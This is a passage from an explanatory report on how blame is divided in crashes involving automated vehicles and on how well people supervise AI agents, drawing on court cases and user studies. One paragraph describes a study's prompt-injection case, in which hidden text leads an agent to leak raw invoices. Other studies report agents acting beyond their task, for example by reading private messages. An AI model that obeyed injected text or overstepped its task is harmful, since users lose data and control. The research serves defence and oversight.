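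The evidence about attention was more damaging. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which disable Autopilot after a driver ignores its warnings. He could clear one by shifting into park and back into drive, and often did. On the day of the crash, he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, for years Tesla judged attention by the force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel, and some owners fooled the system by wedging an orange into the wheel.

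The federal road safety regulator had also criticised Autopilot. It concluded that the system took a lot of control over the car without doing enough to keep drivers engaged, and that its name encouraged them to trust it too much.

The plaintiffs had less evidence that Tesla's marketing had misled McGee in particular. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, but nothing showed that McGee had seen it. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that she had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. In Tesla's own survey in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That share is small, but not negligible for a product sold in such numbers.

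### Dividing the fault

On 1 August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation, even though McGee was no longer a defendant. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* gives the jury's figures before the compensation was reduced to Tesla's share.

| Claimant | Full compensation | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
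| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. That brought the total to $242.6 million. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

The jury was comparing a driver's carelessness with a defect in a product, which can't be measured on the same scale, so the 33% shouldn't be read as a measure of how much Tesla was to blame. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law centre that supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability. Under that rule, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

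The jury expressed blame through the punitive damages. Hanson Bridgett explains that to award them, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning recklessness that amounts to conscious disregard for people's lives. So the jury gave the driver most of the fault and still concluded that the company deserved punishment, two judgments that a single percentage could not have expressed.

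What Tesla owed also depended on who had been hurt, even with the same design and the same division of fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. If McGee had sued over his own injuries, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states. In others, he could have recovered the remaining third of his damages.

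### Tesla's defence and the appeal

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. Tesla wrote that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified any comparable car with all the features they wanted. This is a serious objection because, under Florida law, a design is judged by the state of the art when the product was made. Tesla also argued that drivers had been dropping phones long before Autopilot existed, and the plaintiffs' experts had conceded that McGee might have been distracted without it.

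Tesla then warned that if adding a safety feature exposes a manufacturer to liability whenever a reckless driver misuses it, manufacturers may leave the feature out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that the features in question carry risks of their own. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

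These arguments are strongest for automatic braking and weaker for road restrictions and attention monitoring. Since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac whose hands-free feature worked only on mapped freeways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla's claim holds only because it requires all the features to be in one car. A longer suspension after a strikeout would not have needed better sensors, since Tesla already had the record of McGee's behaviour. Cummings thought that the changes in a later recall would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot that day. It is unknown whether he would then have reached for the phone, but a driver who has to steer has more reason to watch the road.

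The Washington Legal Foundation argues that Autopilot complied with industry standards, including SAE's. If the SAE standard in question is J3016, which is not a safety standard, compliance shows very little about how well drivers will supervise the feature.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked that court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to remove the punitive damages or cut them to three times the net compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to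 erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported.

The interpretation of "net" could change what Tesla owes by tens of millions of dollars. The punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, but 1.6 times the full $129 million. A cap at three times Tesla's share would reduce the award to about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in all. Tesla argues that the Constitution requires a lower limit, equal to its share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

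The plaintiffs also had trouble getting the crash data. Tesla told them that some of it did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it, and in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for violations that were "willful" and "deliberate", Electrek reports. Few victims could have paid for such a search. Courts may struggle to work out what a system did in its last few seconds, since that was hard here even with a death, expert witnesses and years of litigation.

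### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a Level 4 system, and the prototype counted as Level 4 even though it had a test driver. The system was doing all the driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and step in if needed.

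The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents but does not assign legal liability, reconstructed the crash. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it lost track of where she was heading. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to prevent needless emergency braking. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever the test system was driving.

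The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. The Board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

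Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. She was the only person or company convicted, although several parties had contributed to the death.

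### A felony case in California

Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot on 29 December 2019 when his Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. A Tesla engineer testified that the steering and cruise control features were active and that sensors had registered a hand on the wheel. The driver had not braked in the six minutes before the crash.

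Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony charges in the United States against a driver using a widely sold driver assistance system. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, but the victims' families sued Riad and the company.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so Riad was the driver throughout. Because he entered a plea, no jury considered whether Autopilot made his conduct less blameworthy. His hand on the wheel satisfied the car's attention check, but that is poor evidence that a driver is looking at a red light.

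### The empty car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Level 4 robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition out of traffic. But the system had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and didn't detect the person underneath the car. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. Cruise recalled its fleet to change how the software behaves after a collision.

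Regulators turned to the company because there was no driver to question, and they cared at least as much about what Cruise had told them as about the driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise's staff had played a video that was interrupted by connection problems, and they had not described the dragging aloud. The state utilities regulator later imposed a penalty of $112,500, and the federal road safety regulator imposed one of $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. Cruise was therefore held criminally liable for the report, much as the British Act reserves criminal penalties for companies that mislead the regulator.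 Cruise also settled with the pedestrian, for between $8 million and $12 million according to press reports.

### The moral crumple zone

Vasquez may have been what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human nearest to a complex automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

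One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When an indicator light went out, operators believed that a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to handle an unfamiliar emergency. Later attention went more to the operators' and pilots' errors than to the designs that had made those errors likely.

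Tempe is the best fit among the four road cases, though an imperfect one. The safety investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. But Vasquez didn't control the conditions of her job, which Uber chose. She spent hours alone in a car where she rarely had to intervene, with software that gave almost no warning. Uber also paid a settlement and stopped testing in Arizona, so Vasquez bore the criminal liability but not all of the consequences.

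Riad is a less clear example of a crumple zone. He too was the only person prosecuted, and a regulator later found fault with the system he was using. But he was driving an ordinary consumer car, could brake at any time and had chosen to use Autopilot. Calling him a crumple zone would require showing that the design made his inattention much more likely, which the criminal case never tested.

In *Benavides*, Tesla asked the jury to put all the blame on the driver, and the jury refused. It assigned Tesla a third of the fault, and Tesla owed only that share of the compensation. This makes it hard to argue, as Tesla's supporters would, that a wealthy company had to pay for a stranger's recklessness. Their objection is stronger against the $200 million in punitive damages, which depend on whether Tesla's conduct was as bad as the jury thought. The appeals court may disagree with the jury about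 that.

The Cruise car had no operator to blame, but the company's first public statements focused on the hit-and-run driver and left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. What they said was true, since that driver had started the chain of events, but it drew attention away from the part of the accident that the machine had caused. Even when there is no driver to serve as the crumple zone, a company can still try to shift the blame to someone outside the car.

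### How far four cases can take the argument

These cases are unrepresentative, because most such disputes settle, and a settlement normally leaves no public finding of fault. The family of Walter Huang, who died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone, settled on the eve of trial. The cases that reach a jury may be those where the two sides disagreed most about their chances, or where one side turned down an offer it later regretted.

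Juries differ as well. Marquette University Law School reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Judges can also disagree about similar facts. In February 2025, Kuntz (2025), writing for a Florida appeals court, held that the estate of Jeremy Banner, who was killed in a Tesla in 2019, had not shown the level of negligence that punitive damages require. Five months later, a federal jury in Florida awarded $200 million in punitive damages in another case against Tesla. Tesla says the two records are materially identical, and the Eleventh Circuit will have to decide whether it is right.

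The law may also change. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can file it again. In any case, one jury's percentages do not bind the next jury, and a ruling on Florida's product liability law would not settle the question in California.

The four crashes differed in SAE level, but also in the companies, victims, prosecutors and amount of human carelessness involved, so nobody can tell from them how much the level itself affected who was blamed. Finding out would require describing the same crash to many people and changing only who, or what, was driving.

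## Experiments on supervision and blame

Psychologists have found in experiments that when a human and a machine share the driving and both make a mistake, people tend to blame the human more. Whether that is fair depends partly on whether the human could have done better. Researchers have studied that question for much longer than they have studied blame, first in factories and cockpits, then in cars, and recently among people who supervise AI agents.

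### The operator's impossible task

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, but much of the paper could describe a driver using a Level 2 or Level 3 feature. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

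People get bored watching a system that runs itself. Experiments around 1950 found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something that rarely changes. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator faces what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". A company usually automates a decision because the computer makes it faster and better than the operator can, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

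Taking over is hard because skills fade when people don't use them, and because it takes time to work out what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once does so with very little information, usually when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

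Drivers face both problems at Level 2. At Level 3, the user need not watch the road, which removes the first problem but may make the second worse, since the user could have been reading for an hour when the takeover request arrives. Bainbridge's paper based its argument on other people's studies of industrial work, so carmakers could not use it to determine how long a driver would need to take over.

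### How long drivers take to take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the takeover request, or from the hazard itself if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest times don't mean that those drivers couldn't have acted sooner, since in one study drivers who took about 20 seconds had seen a 60-second countdown.

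At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second. A driver who needs 3 seconds to take over travels 83 metres in that time, and one who needs 10 seconds travels 278 metres. Braking hard on a dry road takes roughly another 50 metres, so the first driver needs about 130 metres to stop and the second about 330.

The danger of those extra 200 metres depends on the level. A Level 3 system should keep driving after it sends the request, so a ten-second takeover can be safe if the system detects the problem early enough. A Level 2 feature may give no warning, and then nobody is handling the hazard until the driver notices it.

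Some causes of slow takeovers are avoidable. In comparisons within individual studies, Zhang and colleagues found that holding a phone or another device delayed drivers by 1.33 seconds on average. Using a statistical model of all the studies together, they estimated a delay of about half a second. Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to an alert they could hear or feel than to one they could only see. Age made no clear difference, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

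Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time, because they use it to check the mirrors and adjust their seats. A low average takeover time may therefore only mean that the situations were urgent. In some experiments with short warnings, drivers responded quickly but dangerously, such as by braking or swerving violently. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommended giving drivers more time instead of trying to lower the average.

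They also refused to derive a safe warning time from their data, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and the published averages leave out people who never responded. Two earlier reviewers had considered anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another group had thought 10 seconds adequate. The British minister has to set a transition period in regulations, but this research doesn't provide a number that works for everybody.

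### Watching the driver

Level 2 systems usually counter inattention by monitoring the driver and sounding a warning when attention lapses. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues published three test-track experiments on whether such reminders work. After drivers had supervised nearly faultless automated driving for about half an hour, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large bag in the road. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explaining the system's limits to them beforehand did not prevent the crashes.

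The 21 drivers on the test track had apparently seen the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. George McGee had expected the same of his Tesla in Florida. Monitoring is worth having, since a camera might have detected him reaching for his phone, but it would have detected nothing wrong with the drivers on the test track.

*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) cites this research in a broader argument against how J3016 divides the driving task. Seppelt and colleagues argue that people watch the road well because they are steering, and watch less well once a machine steers for them. The standard treats steering and watching as separate, as if a machine could take over the first without affecting the second. It also leaves out the new work that automation creates, such as monitoring the system, responding to its messages and deciding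 where it is safe to use. One remedy they mention is to have the driver keep steering together with the system. This seems likely to help, though it gives up much of the convenience people buy the feature for.

### Reviewing an agent's work

In the experiments so far, people supervising AI agents have missed a large share of the errors, even though the task should be much easier than supervising a car. An agent normally waits for an answer to an approval prompt, so a reviewer can think for ten minutes without causing an accident.

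*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent that first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The six simulated tasks included exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither.

Involving people did not consistently improve or reduce the agent's success rate. The agent completed the task correctly 54% of the time when people could not intervene, 53% when they could correct its actions, 47% when they could edit the plan and 56% when they could do both. In these averages, gains on some tasks nearly cancel out losses on others. In a task about planning a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and checking its actions raised the success rate from around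 5% to just over 20%. In a task about setting an alarm, the agent's original plan was correct, and letting people edit it but not check the later actions reduced the success rate from 95% to 75%.

Three of the six plans contained mistakes. Of the people who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted the flawed plan, depending on the task. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model that was already old when the study appeared, so its success rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The finding about people's trust is probably less dated, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but also writes more convincing plans.

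A mistake can also be invisible in the step the user approves. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious text hidden in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name looks harmless.

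Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, saw requests like this. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
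| Exact details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, with a statement of what the steps add up to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last display may be better than the log, but the difference could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

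With the ordinary prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests, and with the best display they approved about a quarter. This difference matters for responsibility because users don't design the prompts. Approving a prompt that leaves out the relevant facts is weak evidence that a user was careless, and whoever designed the prompt could have made the mistake easier to catch. But the best display took twice as long to read as the ordinary one, and people still approved many harmful requests with it.

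### Asking less often

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea that people would review more carefully if an agent interrupted them less. In the study, 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and expenses. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or announcing the user's trip in public.

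One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 decided on only 10 of the actions, including all 7 that went too far, because a language model had already approved the other 8. The remaining 35 people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who decided on everything let through 40% of the actions that went too far. Those who received only the 10 selected requests let through 46%, so seeing fewer prompts did not make them stricter. The rule-writers let through 60%, a statistically reliable difference from the people who decided on everything, though some of the rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended.

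The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Some of these decisions were about excessive actions, and people approved two thirds of them. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

Some of these approvals were surely deliberate. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked it to do this, but many travellers would welcome it. Yan measured whether an action was part of the assigned task, not whether the user would mind it. Only 7 of the 34 allowed the public post. Twelve let the agent read private messages, and it is harder to believe that all of them were happy for it to do so.

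### Confidence after success

In programming, an independent test can determine whether the result was wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

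Participants caught and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners in Python caught 17% of the defects, while advanced Python programmers caught 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If programmers lose their skills by delegating the work, as Bainbridge would expect, they will also become worse at checking it.

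A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the drop fits what one user said in an earlier set of interviews: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, but coding agents often fail with tidy code that passes the available tests.

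Dissanayake and colleagues also tried something like driver monitoring, using smart glasses to follow participants' gaze and a watch to record their heart rate and breathing. Neither reliably indicated who would catch a defect. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they found it, they had also spent a larger share of their time not typing. A carmaker can detect that a driver is looking away from the road, but it is much harder to detect whether someone looking at a screen is thinking about what is on it.

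*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes and supervised its work, but 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. For the last study, the researchers designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

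Supervision worked better in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites designed to manipulate visitors with tricks such as hidden terms or preselected extras. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when they were supervising an agent. They often avoided them by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which was safe but left the shopping unfinished. Eight participants said they switched back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result.

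Few people would want an agent if they had to check everything it did, even though doing so would catch more mistakes. One of the eight participants in the preliminary interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025) said that if checking every step were necessary, "I'd rather do it myself." The study found that people were content to check less often when the agent was accurate. This is sensible for each user, but it makes the rare mistakes of a very good agent the most likely to go unnoticed.

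The car and agent studies are most alike in that people often had the evidence in front of them. The test-track drivers were looking at the obstacle, and the programmers had the faulty code on their screens. They could have intervened, but the machine had been doing well and they saw no need to. Having to take over within seconds is mostly a problem for cars. People supervising agents have more trouble working out the combined effect of many earlier steps, which is closer to what Bainbridge's plant operators did when they came in early.

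### Whom people blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) is the preprint of a study that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2020. Participants read about crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and each driver could be a human or a machine. A machine with a human ready to override it resembles a Level 2 car, while a human with a machine as backup resembles a car with a very capable emergency system. The researchers also included ordinary and fully automated cars for comparison.

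When only one of the two drivers made an error, people mostly blamed the one that made it, human or machine. For example, if the second driver intervened needlessly and killed someone, it got more of the blame than the main driver. When both were at fault, because the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second failed to step in, people consistently blamed the machine less than the human. Two humans or two machines sharing the driving got similar amounts of blame, so the difference came from pairing a human with a machine.

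Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty machines. In line with the experiment, the Florida jury in *Benavides* put most of the fault on the driver, but it also punished Tesla. People may hesitate to blame a machine but still be willing to blame the company that built it.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people consider how automation affects drivers when assigning blame. Participants judged crashes in which the automation failed and the driver had to react at once. Participants recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. A moral crumple zone could therefore form even among people who understand how automation affects drivers.

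Blaming a driver who could no longer prevent the crash can be reasonable. We blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time, because he chose to get into the car. The participants might similarly have blamed the driver for switching the feature on, or for having stopped paying attention several minutes earlier. But driving drunk is forbidden and everybody knows it is dangerous, whereas the owner of a Level 2 car is using a legal product as its manufacturer intends, and the gradual loss of attention is a predictable effect of using it. The drunk-driving comparison works for someone who plays a game on his phone at the wheel, but much less well for someone who was watching the road and reacted a second too late.

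None of these experiments involved an AI agent, but the results might apply to one. A user who is asked to approve an agent's actions is in the position of the second driver. If the agent proposes to buy a ticket for the wrong month and the user approves it, both have made an error. If people judge agents as they judge cars, they would blame the user more than the agent.

That prediction is uncertain for several reasons. An agent usually has a deployer and a developer, and people might give these companies the blame that they withhold from the software. The car stories ended with a pedestrian's death, whereas a user who approves the wrong ticket often loses her own money. Observers may feel sorry for her or think she deserved it. Researchers could test the prediction directly by telling everyone the same story about the ticket, varying how clearly the prompt displayed the date, and asking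 participants to divide the blame between the user, the travel site and the company that built the model. They could also tell some participants that most people miss the mistake with that prompt. If the results of Beckers and colleagues carry over, this information would affect the answers less than it should.

### Whether people understand the levels

How much blame a driver deserves also depends on whether she knew what her job was. In July 2018, Seppelt and colleagues, from MIT's AgeLab and Consumer Reports, surveyed 292 people online. In the survey, 111 people read the SAE names with short definitions of the six levels, and the other 181 read one of three sets of simpler terms, such as "supervised driving". For each type of automation, respondents ticked the jobs they thought they would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the environment, responding in an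 emergency, or none of these.

People scored an average of 2.77 out of 5, only slightly above the 2.5 they would average by tossing a coin for each of the five boxes, even though the definitions were on the screen. They did best at the two ends of the scale, where the human does everything or nothing. The simpler terms raised scores for some types and lowered them for others. Scores for "conditional self-driving", for example, were well below those for the SAE's "high driving automation".

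The respondents were 62 or 63 years old on average, and many presumably found the survey through the AgeLab's website, so they don't represent all drivers. But they were experienced drivers and car owners, and they did badly on the middle levels, where a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

Seppelt and colleagues concluded that consumers may need only two words. A person is "driving" if the design expects a driver in the driver's seat, and "riding" if the car can operate without one. These terms are appealing because people can tell whether they are driving without remembering how Level 2 differs from Level 3.

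Level 3 is the difficult case. Seppelt and colleagues regard the user's readiness to take over as a form of monitoring, so they would presumably call it driving, but British law treats a user-in-charge as not responsible for the driving. A user who believes she is "driving" will at least err on the side of caution, but a company that sells her a car in which she can read a book will not want to call that driving.

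Clearer wording can only help people who would do their job if they knew what it was. The drivers in Victor's study had heard an explanation of the system's limits, and the Python programmers knew that the automatic checks were incomplete, but many in both groups still failed to do their job.

### Simulators and stories

Nearly all of the 129 takeover studies used driving simulators, and only 5 used a real car. People in a simulator know that they cannot get hurt, which may make them slower. But they also know that researchers are watching, and they often go through several takeovers in one session. Since drivers are about one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, the published averages are probably better than what a driver would manage if the car had not requested a takeover in six months.

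Failures were also too frequent in the agent experiments to represent ordinary use. Half of the requests in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, and a third of the programming tasks contained a hidden defect. An agent that failed so often in ordinary use would soon lose its users. If attention fades after a run of successes, people who supervise a reliable agent will catch a smaller share of its mistakes than the participants did.

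The low stakes may have the opposite effect. Yan paid participants $10 for about eleven minutes, and the agent could not touch their real money or messages. Someone whose own bank account is at risk might read the prompt more carefully. It is hard to know which effect is larger, so the percentages from these studies are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often real users will miss something.

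Written scenarios have a different weakness. They specify who made a mistake, which the parties to a real case often dispute. Survey participants also have nothing at stake when they rate blame, and their ratings don't decide a case. Jurors can hear evidence for weeks, follow a judge's instructions and have to agree on a result, and the amount they award may depend on an insurer or a rule of law that has little to do with blame.

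Researchers have to use records of ordinary driving and ordinary work with AI agents to find out how attentive people are when failures are rare and they bear the losses themselves.

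## Records of cars and AI agents in use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and MIT's AgeLab studied 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. Within a month, the drivers learned to silence the car's attention warnings sooner, but they did not become more attentive (*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS, 2024).

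### A month with a Level 2 car

The 14 drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these, they had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to register. They usually stopped the warning within three seconds by nudging the wheel. The warnings escalated 72 times because the driver responded too slowly, and in 16 of those cases Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, a pattern similar to George McGee's 23 strikeouts before the Florida crash.

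Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned what the car measured, and around the time of each warning they looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more than they had at first. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that its customers were paying more attention.

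In a second study, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 with a Level 2 system for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more with the system on than when driving by hand. Volvo updated the software during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, recruited because its members drove a lot on highways, was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The researchers couldn't tell whether the software changes caused any of the differences.

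Automating the steering seems to affect drivers' attention more than automating the speed. In an earlier field study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers who used only adaptive cruise control were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving manually. This fits the argument by Seppelt and colleagues that people watch the road well because they are steering. It also suggests that letting drivers steer while the system stays on could help, an idea IIHS explored in a survey of 1,260 owners, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop steering. Having to switch the system back on after every correction gives drivers a reason not to make corrections.

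Not every study found an immediate loss of attention. The AAA Foundation, a traffic safety charity, found signs that drivers new to Level 2 pay more attention than when driving by hand. After about six weeks their attention had fallen, at least on easy roads. All these studies are small, and participants knew researchers were observing them, so ordinary owners may well be less careful.

### What insurance claims add

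IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence that Level 2 systems increase or reduce crashes. If drivers pay less attention at Level 2, crashes could increase unless the system prevents as many as the inattention causes. The organisations used claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Neither Nissan's Level 2 system nor BMW's produced a further benefit.

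In police records, Nissan Rogues with the Level 2 system were in 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those with no crash avoidance features. Rogues with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring were in 54% fewer. But Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found the same apparent benefit on slow roads, where few people would switch the Level 2 system on. The difference was greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with that system were more likely to have good headlights, which may explain part of the apparent benefit.

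Neither set of records shows whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and the cars were between five and eleven years old by 2024. So the studies don't rule out that a newer system prevents crashes, or that an older one caused some while it was running. They do weaken one argument for Level 2, that drivers can safely pay less attention because the system makes up for it.

### The people behind driverless cars

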